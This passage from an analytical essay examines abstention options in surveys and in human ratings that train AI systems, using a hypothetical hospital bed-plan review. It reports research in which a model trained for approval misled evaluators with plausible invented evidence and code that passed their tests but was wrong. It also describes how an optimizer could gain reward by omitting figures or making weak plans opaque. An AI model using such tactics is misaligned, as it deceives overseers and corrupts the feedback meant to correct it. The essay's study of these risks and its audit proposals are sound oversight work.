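Both explanations predict these results, so Elkjær and Wlezien looked at two other measures, the first of which was confidence. People who gave an opinion were surer of it if the questionnaire had offered "don't know", by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 for the estate tax. This is probably because unsure people chose "don't know" instead of giving an opinion, not because anyone became more certain. We would expect this if people who answer "don't know" really don't know. Satisficing could also produce some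 of the difference, because people with weak opinions may be both unsure and unwilling to think further.

The second measure was the balance of opinion among those who gave one. If people guess when they can't say "don't know", the result should move towards 50–50. Across all eight issues, the average movement was 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The effect was larger among the 18% of respondents who knew least about politics. Offering the option moved their support away from an even split on five issues:

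| Issue | Change among the least informed (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10.0 | 0.019 |
| Abortion | 7.2 | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 | 0.023 |
| Transgender people in the military | 5.0 | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 | 0.21 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the option had no effect. With eight issues, chance alone would produce fewer than one p-value below 0.05 on average, so finding three is some evidence of real guessing. Border security, capital gains tax and vaccine mandates didn't show the predicted pattern. The best-informed respondents hardly changed on the five issues in the table.

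Random guessing may not explain the whole estate tax result. Among the least informed people who gave an opinion when they could say "don't know", 39% wanted to keep the tax. Random guessing would put that figure at 50%, which is 11 points higher. If 60% of the group would have said "don't know", and all of them guessed when they couldn't, support for keeping the tax would rise by 0.6 × 11, or about 7 points. The estimate of 10 points is imprecise enough to be consistent with this, but some people may have answered from a general impression, perhaps of the word "tax".

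Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that both explanations are partly right. On familiar issues, and among well-informed people, the option mostly lets respondents avoid effort. On obscure issues, it also removes guesses by people who know little. A reviewer seeing an eighty-page bed plan for the first time is probably more like someone asked about the estate tax than someone asked about abortion, so this is a reason to keep the button.

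### An option has to be visible

The respondents who were not shown a "don't know" option could still skip any question, but they did so only 10 times in 19,240. Nearly everyone without an opinion therefore gave one, which means that being allowed to abstain has little effect if people have to remember that they can.

A Dutch experiment found the same thing. In *Public opinion without opinions*, van de Maat (2019) gave each of 5,728 internet panel members one of four versions of a questionnaire with 14 questions on subjects such as euthanasia and the pension age.

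| Version of the questionnaire | Questions left unanswered | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| Question mentions "don't know" and the answers include it | 16% | 196 seconds |
| Answers include "don't know" | 14% | 186 seconds |
| People can skip but see no such answer | 1% | 183 seconds |
| People must answer | 0% | 181 seconds |

Adding a visible "don't know" option raised the abstention rate from 1% to 14%, and also mentioning it in the question raised the rate only slightly further. The rate also varied by subject. In the first version, 39% of people said "don't know" when asked whether the United Nations has too little power. A hospital's abstention rate therefore depends partly on the design of its rating form. If the hospital hid the abstain button in a menu, abstentions would probably fall sharply even if the plans were no clearer. An organization can also discourage abstention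 by pressing interviewers to get answers or by paying raters less for answering "unsure".

If people used the option to finish sooner, the versions that offered it should have taken less time. They took slightly more, which van de Maat considers strong evidence against "don't know" being an easy way out. But the times don't rule that out. Only the first version took significantly longer, and it had more text to read. It took 10 seconds longer than the second over 14 questions, or 0.7 seconds per question, which may just be the time needed to read an extra phrase. A few people could also have rushed without lowering the average if others thought longer.

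The balance of opinion among those who answered was nearly the same in all four versions, so the people who would have said "don't know" seem to have answered much like everyone else when they had to. But such a comparison can easily miss guessing. If 65% of people with opinions favour something and 30% of the sample guesses, the overall figure falls only to 60.5%. If opinion is evenly divided, guessing doesn't change the result at all. This may not matter to a politician who wants to know the majority view, but it matters more for a reward model, which learns from individual verdicts on particular plans and can learn from a guess to favour an irrelevant feature.

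### Hiding in the middle

Even when "don't know" is a visible option, some people without an opinion prefer an answer that looks like one. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, studied answers such as "neither agree nor disagree". In 2008, interviewers asked 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers recorded "don't know" if people volunteered it, but it wasn't on the answer card.

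Between 12% and 30% of people chose the middle answer, depending on the question. The interviewer then asked them whether they had an opinion that was "right in the middle" or didn't really have an opinion. On the three questions, only 13%, 16% and 25% of them said their opinion was in the middle, and most of the others had no opinion. Sturgis and colleagues call a middle answer from someone with no opinion a "face-saving don't know", because it hides ignorance without being false. Someone who knows nothing about nanotechnology can truthfully say they think it neither important nor unimportant.

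People with more education were more likely to hide their ignorance by choosing the middle answer. Among people with no opinion about nanotechnology, the odds of choosing it over an open "don't know" were about three times as high for those with a degree as for those with no qualifications. Interest in the subject had a similar effect on the other two questions. Laziness does not easily explain these results, which fit the idea that people who feel they ought to have an opinion are embarrassed not to have one.

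Sturgis and colleagues tested whether people chose the middle answer because the card didn't include "don't know". They repeated two of the questions with a new sample and put "don't know" on half the cards. The share who chose the middle answer hardly changed. Even with "don't know" on the card, 36% of the people without an opinion on the European Commission chose the middle answer, as did 44% of those without an opinion on modified food. But "I don't really have an opinion" was also the easiest reply to the follow-up question, so some people may have used it to avoid explaining themselves.

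These questions all concerned subjects most people seldom think about, and Sturgis and colleagues expect less hiding on familiar ones. But an expert reviewing an AI system's plan may feel even more pressure to have a view than a member of the public does. If a hospital asked reviewers to score plans from 1 to 5, a 3 could mean the plan was mediocre or the reviewer didn't understand it. A plan nobody could follow would then get a neutral score, even though the form had a "cannot judge" button.

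### Does "don't know" hide knowledge?

Questions of fact are closer to the reviewer's task, since researchers can check the answers. Political surveys often test knowledge, for example by asking who holds a certain office, and they traditionally encourage people to say "don't know" if they are unsure. Mondak and Davis argued in *Asked and Answered* (2001) that this practice underestimates what people know. Some people with partial knowledge would answer correctly if the interviewer encouraged them to try, while others are more willing to guess, so two equally knowledgeable people can get different scores.

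When people who would have said "don't know" have to choose an answer, some will be right by luck. If s is the share who know the answer and the others guess among k answers, the share who get it right is:

s + (1 − s)/k

With four possible answers, 25% of people would be right by guessing even if nobody knew the answer. If 40% were right, 20% would have known the answer.

In *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (2011), Luskin and Bullock compared versions of knowledge questions that encouraged "don't know" answers, discouraged them or did neither. When people chose from a list, discouraging "don't know" produced many more correct answers, but lucky guessing would account for most of the increase. When people had to answer in their own words, which makes lucky guesses rare, the increase was real but small. So most people who say "don't know" to a factual question seem to mean it. This doesn't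 contradict Krosnick's results, because people can form an opinion during an interview even though they can't work out a fact such as who the chief justice is.

A bed plan has elements of both. The reviewer can't guess how many nurses the recovery unit has, but with more effort they could find the number in the full plan. To estimate how many abstaining reviewers could have judged the plan, the hospital could ask a sample of them for a verdict anyway and compare it with the panel's. If there are two possible verdicts (k = 2) and 30 of 40 reviewers were right, s would be 0.5, meaning that about half of them had a sound basis for judging the plan. If fewer than 20 were right, the description was probably misleading them, because random guessing would get about 20 right.

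### Ratings of AI output

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this literature to the ratings that train AI systems. They argue that developers have worked hard on how to combine people's preferences without first checking that the ratings reflect preferences. They searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One person rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

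Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical question and answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that people seemed to construct on the spot. In one of the 14, a person gave different ratings to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. The classification depends on the researchers' view of which subjects people could plausibly have preferences about, so it can't show that the person who rated the greeting had no preference. It also doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among people who answered consistently.

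In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, and researchers compared pairs of similar requests. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and another version of the request 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, but the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, so some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

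Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. If inconsistency were only random noise, one would expect the averages to be similar. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

The 18.6% should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the paper measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, compared with their ratings in general. Someone who carefully separated dangerous questions about drugs from harmless ones would also score as inconsistent. Second, the paper's detailed account, which describes repeated samples of five raters, reports that verdicts flipped for 17 requests when the samples came only from the more consistent half of raters, but also for 11 when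 they came only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts were evidently so close that almost any change of raters could flip them.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that statistical models of noisy raters are not enough to handle inconsistency, because a rating with no information in it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and because these models usually assume errors in both directions. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which vary with the content and appear even among people who pass attention checks. Checking everyone's consistency would be expensive, but they estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They concede that it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

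They did not test an abstention option. Raters might not have used a "cannot judge" button for the greeting, because the exchange is easy to understand. They had no reason to prefer one number to another, but people may not think of that as being unable to judge.

Other raters of AI answers are inconsistent too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. In Converse's simple model, this would mean that they had a firm preference in only about 36% of cases. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be much higher or lower, but the result suggests that people guess in a fair number of forced choices.

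### Who abstains, and what they mean by it

When raters can abstain, they do so more often on hard cases. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) analyses the answers of ten people who each saw 2,999 consumer complaints and could decline to label them. They abstained on 2.8% of the complaints that were easiest for a computer model to classify and on 17.3% of the hardest. Abstention rates varied even more between people, from about 3% to 25%. A system trained on such answers could lower its abstention rate by catering to the one or two people who abstain most.

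In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. They abstained more often on questions they considered difficult, but they agreed little on which questions were difficult. Seven of the nine AI models that did the same task abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. A developer who replaced the physicians with these models would lose most of the information in the physicians' abstentions.

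The instructions told the physicians to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, but to mark it incorrect if it was too vague for anyone to judge. Under this rule, a system can't protect weak answers by making them vague. But the rule depends on reviewers knowing whether they lack expertise or the answer is too vague. The results on face-saving suggest that some would rather blame the text, which would penalize sound plans that are merely difficult.

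An unexplained abstention can also mean something unrelated to difficulty. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at chatbot conversations whose raters could answer "N/A" to any question. When asked how well the chatbot recovered from errors, most raters who answered "N/A" meant that it hadn't made any. Counting "N/A" as a failure to judge would have penalized the chatbot for making no mistakes.

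### What a system gains from tired reviewers

If reviewers abstained only when they couldn't follow a plan, a system could avoid abstentions only by helping them follow it or by making them think that they did. Satisficing adds a third way, which is to make giving a verdict less work. The abstention rate then has two parts:

abstention rate = i + (1 − i) × f

Let i be the share of reviewers who can't judge the plan from its description. Of the rest, a share f could judge it but don't make the effort. For simplicity, we assume that everyone who can't judge the plan abstains. In an invented example, i is 20% and f is 25%, so 40% of all reviewers abstain. The optimizer can either make the plan clearer without shortening the page, or cut the page to a few lines and leave out the staffing figures.

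| | Can't judge (i) | Could judge but don't (f) | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Clearer plan, same length | 5% | 25% | 28.75% |
| Shorter page without staffing figures | 25% | 5% | 28.75% |

Both changes reduce abstentions by the same amount, although the shorter page leaves more reviewers unable to judge the plan. If the average rating is also the same, training won't favor the clearer plan, and cutting text is probably the easier change to learn. The abstention rate doesn't show whether a page is short because the plan is simple or because it leaves out the nurses.

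Training may also favour familiar plans. Americans said "don't know" about the estate tax far more often than about abortion, and reviewers may similarly find it easier to judge a plan that resembles last winter's. A new and better way to allocate beds would then earn less reward, even if every reviewer could have understood it with a little more work.

Removing the button wouldn't make reviewers work harder. According to satisficing theory, people who want to save effort will find another acceptable answer, which may be "good" for a plan that reads well. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts can judge the citations in AI answers lazily, and suggests tools that show reviewers the relevant passage of each source. A similar tool for the hospital could open the full plan at the staffing table, which would lower f without removing anything from the page.

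The hospital can also measure how much of its abstention rate comes from fatigue by showing plans in random order. Plans at the end of a shift would then be no harder on average than those at the start, so any rise in abstentions over the shift must come from the reviewers. The hospital could then shorten shifts, or stop counting late abstentions against the system. Random order wouldn't reveal reviewers who were unwilling to make an effort from the start, so the hospital would still need to ask some of those who abstained for a verdict and check it against the panel's.

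## What happens when those who collect answers are pressed to avoid refusals?

Survey organizations are probably the closest human equivalent of an optimizer that is rewarded more when fewer reviewers abstain. Their clients often require a minimum response rate, the share of eligible people in the sample who give an interview, and the organizations in turn press their interviewers to meet it. Researchers have studied how this pressure affects survey results for decades. No one has tested whether an AI system that works to reduce abstentions would have similar effects, so the comparison is only an analogy.

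### How interviewers reduce refusals

In 2016, the national teams of the European Social Survey, which interviews people face to face, had to aim for a response rate of 70%. Stoop, Koch and colleagues (2016) explain how in *Field Procedures in the European Social Survey Round 8*. Interviewers send a letter a few days ahead, then visit each address at least four times over at least two weeks, including one evening and one weekend. Paying people also helps, and cash seems to work better when they receive it before agreeing to take part than when they receive it for a finished interview.

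At the door, interviewers adapt what they say to the person's apparent worries, which researchers call tailoring. They avoid questions that invite a "no", such as whether the person can spare a few minutes, and if the moment seems bad, they leave before the person can refuse outright. If someone still refuses, a different, more experienced interviewer tries again two or three weeks later. In an earlier round, these second attempts raised the response rate by more than 3 percentage points in over ten countries, and by 15 points in one.

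Interviewers can also probe a "don't know" by repeating the question or asking which answer comes closest. This may draw out a real opinion from someone who was saving effort, or a guess from someone who has no opinion.

Leaving staffing out of a plan's description gives reviewers less reason to abstain, much as an interviewer gives people less chance to refuse by not asking whether they can spare a few minutes.

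### What missing answers do to an estimate

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises because people who didn't answer differ from those who did. Let w be the share of the sample that didn't answer, R the average among respondents and N the average among nonrespondents. The average for the whole sample is (1 − w) × R + w × N, so an estimate based only on respondents is wrong by:

bias = R − [(1 − w) × R + w × N] = w × (R − N)

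The bias is large only if many people are missing and they differ a lot from the rest. NORC's *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, points out that this formula is difficult to apply because researchers know w but usually don't know N, since nonrespondents didn't answer.

In the hospital, the bed plans correspond to the people in the sample. Suppose reviewers rate 60 of 100 plans and call 48 of those good, which is 80%. Even if every rating is correct, the true share of good plans among all 100 could be anywhere from 48%, if all 40 unrated plans are bad, to 88%, if all 40 are good. The range is as wide as the share of unrated plans. If up to 6 of the 60 ratings might be wrong, it widens to between 42% and 94%.

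A hospital could narrow this range by pressing reviewers for more verdicts, but whether its estimate improves depends on which plans they then rate. Suppose 20 of the 40 unrated plans are good, so the true share of good plans is 68%. The hospital then gets verdicts on another 20 plans in one of three ways.

| | Plans rated | Rated good | Estimated share | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 60 | 48 | 80% | +12 |
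| Verdicts on the 20 easiest plans | 80 | 66 | 82.5% | +14.5 |
| Correct verdicts on a random 20 | 80 | 58 | 72.5% | +4.5 |
| Partly guessed verdicts on a random 20 | 80 | 62 | 77.5% | +9.5 |

In the second row, 18 of the 20 easiest plans are good, perhaps because simple plans tend to be both easier to rate and better. The share of unrated plans has halved, yet the bias has grown, because nearly all the plans that remain unrated are bad. In the last row, reviewers rate 14 of the 20 randomly chosen plans as good, but only 10 are. The abstention rate is the same in the last three rows.

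Stoop and colleagues warn that survey teams who want a high response rate do best to return to "soft" refusals, such as people who were merely busy, but that this usually doesn't reduce bias and sometimes increases it. Returning to a random sample of everyone who refused leads to a lower response rate but is a better way to find out whether the results are biased. *Science and survey management* notes that concentrating on people who are likely to respond also tends to give a larger sample at a lower cost per case.

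### Does a higher response rate mean less bias?

*Consequences of Reducing Nonresponse in a National Telephone Survey* (Keeter et al., 2000) reports the results of two telephone surveys that asked American adults identical questions. The standard survey took five days, interviewed adults who were at home when the interviewer called, and had a response rate of 36.0%. The rigorous survey took eight weeks, selected people at random from all the adults in each household, and had a response rate of 60.6%.

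Across 91 comparisons, the two surveys differed by about 2 percentage points on average and never by more than 9. Most of the statistically significant differences were in demographic items, and very few were in social and political attitudes. Pew Research Center (2004) repeated the experiment and again found little difference.

An average difference of 2 points is close to what chance alone would produce between two samples of a thousand people, so the extra seven weeks changed the results very little. But the rigorous survey missed about 40% of its sample, and people who refuse every survey were absent from both. If those people would have answered differently, both surveys were wrong in the same direction.

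Researchers need an outside standard to detect such a shared error. In *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, Keeter, Hatley and colleagues compared Pew's telephone polls with government surveys in which most people sampled took part. By 2016, the polls' response rate had fallen to about 9%, but the average gap on 13 questions about demographics, lifestyle and health was 2.7 percentage points, almost the same as in 2012 (2.8). The share of people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans also stayed close to that in the General Social Survey.

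On other questions, the polls were far off. In the telephone poll, 46% of people said they had worked with neighbours on a local problem, compared with 8% in the government survey. Keeter and colleagues attribute such gaps to public-spirited people being more likely to agree to an interview. If nonresponse explains the whole gap, the formula implies that only about 4% of nonrespondents had worked with their neighbours, because 0.09 × 46 + 0.91 × 4.2 ≈ 8.

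So polls with the same low response rate can be accurate on one question and badly biased on another, depending on whether people's answers are related to their willingness to take part. The hospital's ratings could be biased in this way. A person's party has little to do with whether they pick up the phone, but a plan's quality may have a lot to do with whether reviewers can follow it, especially if the optimizer gains by making weak plans opaque.

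Groves and Peytcheva (2008) examined 959 estimates from 59 surveys, using characteristics that were also known for nonrespondents. They found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias of its estimates. Brick and Tourangeau re-examined these data in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* (2017). Wagner explains in *response rates and responsive design* (2017) that they combined the estimates from each survey into a single score and compared the 59 scores. The scores were more closely related to response rates, although the result depended somewhat on how Brick and Tourangeau calculated them.

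The two findings are compatible. Bias varies so much from one question to the next that the response rate is a poor predictor of the bias in any single estimate, but a survey with a high response rate may still be less biased on average. Organizations that achieve high response rates may also be more careful in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that pressing people for answers reduces bias.

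Sturgis, Williams and colleagues, in *Fieldwork effort, response rate, and the distribution of survey outcomes*, examined the effect of persistence more directly. For more than 500 questions from six British face-to-face surveys, they compared the answers collected up to each visit with those of the final sample. After one visit, the share of people giving a particular answer was on average 1.6 percentage points from its final value. The difference fell to 0.7 points after three visits and 0.4 after five. They conclude that making many visits and converting soft refusals are not cost-effective ways to reduce error. However, the final samples still lacked 24% to 46% of eligible people, whose answers might have been different.

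Other recent work supports the same conclusion. Hendra and Hill (2019), in *Rethinking Response Rates*, found little relationship between response rates and bias, and questioned the 80% target typical of federally funded evaluations in the United States. *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias* reports that even samples with a 10% response rate can be highly accurate in certain cases. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Response Rates Overview* (2022) advises readers to treat all response rates with scepticism.

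People who first refused may also give worse answers. Sturgis and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that reluctant and unengaged respondents give poorer data, which may offset the benefit of including them. The same could happen at a hospital that asks its reviewers to reconsider every abstention, so it should record which verdicts were given under pressure and check them separately.

### When interviewers take shortcuts

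An interviewer can raise the response rate without getting any more interviews by recording refusals as empty homes, which don't count as eligible. If 50 people give interviews and 50 refuse, the response rate is 50%. If the interviewer records 20 of those refusals as empty homes, the rate rises to 50/80, or 62.5%.

*Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020) describes this trick and several others. Some interviewers question whoever is at home instead of the person in the sample. Others ask a few easy questions and make up the remaining answers, and some make up the entire interview. A US Census Bureau study from the 1980s confirmed 140 cases of falsification. In 72% of them, interviewers had made up whole interviews, and in another 17%, they had listed occupied homes as vacant.

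Unusually high success rates can be a sign that interviewers are faking interviews. In a survey about sexually transmitted diseases in Baltimore in the late 1990s, six interviewers had success rates between 54% and 85%, while the others together achieved 31%. The researchers contacted the six interviewers' respondents again and concluded that nearly half of their 451 interviews were fake.

Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, describe a similar case in a survey of refugees in Germany, where three of the 98 interviewers falsified interviews. Their combined response rate was 77.7%, compared with 48.4% for the rest, and the one who invented all her interviews reached 85.8%. Although the three supplied 7.3% of the interviews with individuals, the fakes barely raised the survey's overall response rate, which was 48.7%.

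Schwanhäuser and colleagues review earlier research which found that interviewers who invent answers tend to fill in every multiple-choice question and to choose the middle of a scale over its ends. Invented interviews can therefore look more complete than real ones. A survey organization that judged interviewers by how few blanks they left would favour those who made up their data.

It is less clear how much of this results from the way organizations pay and judge interviewers. Stoop and colleagues report that some survey teams offer bonuses, and warn that paying only for completed interviews may encourage interviewers to swap in easier respondents without recording the change. DeMatteis and colleagues found mixed evidence. In one German study, face-to-face interviewers paid per interview recorded fewer names of respondents' friends and contacts than telephone interviewers paid by the hour.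 Recording fewer names saved them follow-up questions, but the two groups also differed in how closely supervisors could watch them. Another study compared telephone interviewers under both kinds of pay and found no difference in how they handled questions that lead to follow-ups.

Falsification also seems to be uncommon where organizations check for it. In Census Bureau surveys of the 1980s, estimated rates ranged from 0.4% to 6.5%. Organizations typically recontact 5–15% of respondents to verify that the interview took place. Olbrich found that recording interviews substantially reduced interviewer errors that were probably deliberate.

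Some interviewers adapt to the checks. DeMatteis and colleagues describe one in Kuwait who copied his own interviews and changed every tenth answer so that the copies wouldn't look like duplicates. A program that searched for near-duplicates flagged 122 of his 123 interviews, which a search for exact copies would have missed.

The optimizer normally can't fill in the reviewers' forms, so it can't invent ratings as these interviewers invented answers. The closer parallel is a plan description that gets a rating without giving the reviewer any basis for one. In both cases, the record shows a response where a blank would be more accurate.

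### Following up a random sample

Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in 2004), proposed what became the standard remedy. They combined a cheap method that many people ignore with an expensive one that few people escape:

1. Post a questionnaire to a large sample.
2. Draw a random subsample of the people who don't reply.
3. Interview everyone in the subsample in person.
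4. Use their average as the estimate of N, the average among all nonrespondents.

The estimate for the whole sample is then (1 − w) × R + w × N, using a measured value of N instead of a guess. The organization doesn't need to interview every nonrespondent, but it has to try much harder with the few it selects. If many of them refuse again, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

Surveys have used this method ever since, according to Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*. In the American Community Survey, for example, the Census Bureau tries to reach people by post in the first month and by telephone in the second, then selects a subsample of those it still hasn't reached. NORC's *NRFU Impact on Panel Composition* reports that following up people who had not joined a survey panel cut the error in the panel's share of 18-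 to 24-year-olds from 5.6% to 1.0%. An error in a panel's age mix is easier to check than an error in its measure of people's opinions.

At the hospital, the panel of experienced planners could examine a random 10 of the 40 unrated plans in full. If 5 are good, the estimate for all 100 plans is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. Chance could still distort an estimate that relies on only ten of the unrated plans, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 79%. That is about half as wide as the range from 48% to 88% that the hospital started with. The selection has to be random, because a panel that picks the unrated plans that look quickest to judge repeats the mistake of the survey team that returns only to soft refusals.

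The 68% still depends on the reviewers' 60 ratings being correct, so the panel should also examine a random sample of the rated plans. Suppose it checks 12 of the 48 plans rated good and finds 3 bad. That suggests that about a quarter of the 48, or 12 plans, are bad. If the "bad" ratings are all correct, the estimate falls to 36 + 20 = 56 good plans out of 100. Survey organizations similarly contact respondents again to verify completed interviews.

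The hospital could take more of this second sample from ratings that reviewers gave with confidence, because confident mistakes are likely to go unnoticed, while reviewers who are unsure may ask for help anyway. As long as the hospital knows each plan's chance of selection, it can correct for the uneven sampling in the overall figures.

Taking both samples at regular intervals would help the hospital distinguish the ways the system may have adapted. The figures below are invented.

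| | Bad plans among the unrated | Errors among confident ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system adapts | 50% | 10% |
| Plans become clearer | 50% | 5% |
| Descriptions become smoother | 50% | 35% |
| Weak plans become opaque | 80% | 10% |

A sample of the unrated plans is needed to see whether weak plans are collecting there, and a sample of the confident ratings to see whether smoother descriptions are misleading reviewers.

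Small samples can detect only large changes. Suppose the hospital examines ten confident ratings, which would take the panel ten weeks, and raises an alarm if at least three are wrong. The alarm would go off 74% of the time if the true error rate had risen to 35%, and would go off falsely 7% of the time if the rate were still 10%. A rise from 10% to 15% would usually go unnoticed.

### An interviewer doesn't write the question

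Survey interviewers mostly influence who answers. Someone else writes the questions, and interviewers are supposed to read them as written. When an interviewer persuades a reluctant person to take part, the survey usually gains an opinion that the person already had. This helps explain why weeks of extra effort moved the results by only a point or two.

The optimizer writes both the plan and its description, so it can change what the reviewer judges as well as whether they judge it. A misleading description can lead the reviewer to an opinion they would not have formed from the full plan. The survey findings therefore give little reason to expect that pressure to avoid abstentions would leave the hospital's ratings unchanged.

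Someone who refuses to tell an interviewer how they voted usually knows the answer, so a second visit may get the correct one. A reviewer who abstained because they couldn't follow a plan may still not understand it a few days later, so the hospital has to bring in a better-informed judge. The follow-up then shows whether the unrated plans are good, which may differ from how the reviewers would have rated them.

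Interviewers may avoid cheating because they know someone could check their work and they could lose their jobs. But an audit affects an optimizer only if its results change the reward or lead developers to change the training. If the results change the reward, the optimizer may eventually adapt its descriptions to the panel too, although a panel that reads the full plan is much harder to mislead.

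The optimizer's control over the plan also has an advantage, because the optimizer can replace a confusing plan with a simpler one, while an interviewer who keeps hearing "don't know" can't simplify the question. Pressure against abstention could therefore improve the plans reviewers see, though it seldom improves the questions in a survey.

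## What happens to evaluators' doubts when a model is trained for approval?

The experiment closest to the hospital's situation is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a language model's answers before and after it was trained for approval, and they could answer "unsure". They approved many more wrong answers after the training, although other researchers later found serious flaws in how the models had been trained.

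### The experiment

Evaluators judged the model's work on two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In programming, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average). Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

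Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the question answering. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had written each answer before or after training.

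The reward for training came from automatic stand-ins for human judgment, not from these evaluators. For question answering, one reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from users' choices between chatbot answers on the website Chatbot Arena. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

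| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

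The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the condition, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Satisficing doesn't explain it either, because evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

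### Why people approved wrong answers

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. One began by defending the first answer and ended by defending the second, and others contained invented, irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented statistics and selected quotations were more believable.

After training, the programs were harder to read. Wrong programs had more complicated logic and were less often divided into small named parts. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, which the trained model's wrong programs often passed. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%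 of the full set but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

The programs became less legible, but people approved more of them because the tests gave people another reason to feel sure. Similarly, a reviewer who can't follow the overflow rules in a bed plan might check that the bed totals add up and then see no need to abstain.

### What a right to abstain would have caught

Evaluators stated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with 50% labelled as unsure. Wen and colleagues counted only 75% and 100% as approval. They also paid bonuses, and write that they "explicitly tried to disincentivize" the unsure answer. If q is an evaluator's chance of being right about a program, the average payments in dollars were:

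- full confidence: 9q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 8q
- 75% confidence: 4q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + 2q
- unsure: 2

Someone with no idea whether a program worked could earn $5 on average by guessing and claiming full confidence, but $2 by admitting doubt. Claiming full confidence paid best for everyone whose guesses were at least as good as chance. The number of unsure answers therefore probably understates people's doubts. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence as true probabilities.

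A hospital could instead set the payments to match Chow's rule. With an abstention cost of 0.2, it could pay $5 for a correct verdict, nothing for a wrong one and $4 for "cannot judge". A reviewer would then earn more on average from a verdict than from abstaining only if the verdict were more than 80% likely to be right. But a lazy reviewer could earn $4 every time without reading anything. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option without penalty and tracking how often people choose it.

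Nobody has repeated the experiment with a rule for abstaining, so we can only infer from the published results what such a rule would have changed. The simplest rule would leave an output unrated whenever the evaluator was unsure. It would have prevented none of the wrong approvals in the table, because the evaluators who gave them were all at least 75% confident. At most, it could have turned some rejections into abstentions. In the first condition, evaluators withheld approval from 59.0% of wrong answers before training and 34.9% afterwards. Training therefore reduced the share of wrong answers on which evaluators could have abstained.

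A stricter rule would also leave outputs unrated at 75% confidence. Under Chow's rule, that is right if the cost of abstaining is below 0.25. Its effect would have differed between the tasks:

- In question answering, training led people to approve more wrong answers with full confidence. Even the strict rule would have missed more of them after training than before.
- In programming, most of the additional wrong approvals came with 75% confidence, so the strict rule would probably have caught most of the increase. It would also have left an unknown number of correct programs unrated.

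The programmers' doubts were probably real. Someone with a 75% chance of being right would have earned $7 on average by claiming full confidence and $3.50 by reporting 75%, so they had no financial reason to report doubt. But if such doubts began to lower the model's reward, training might remove them as well.

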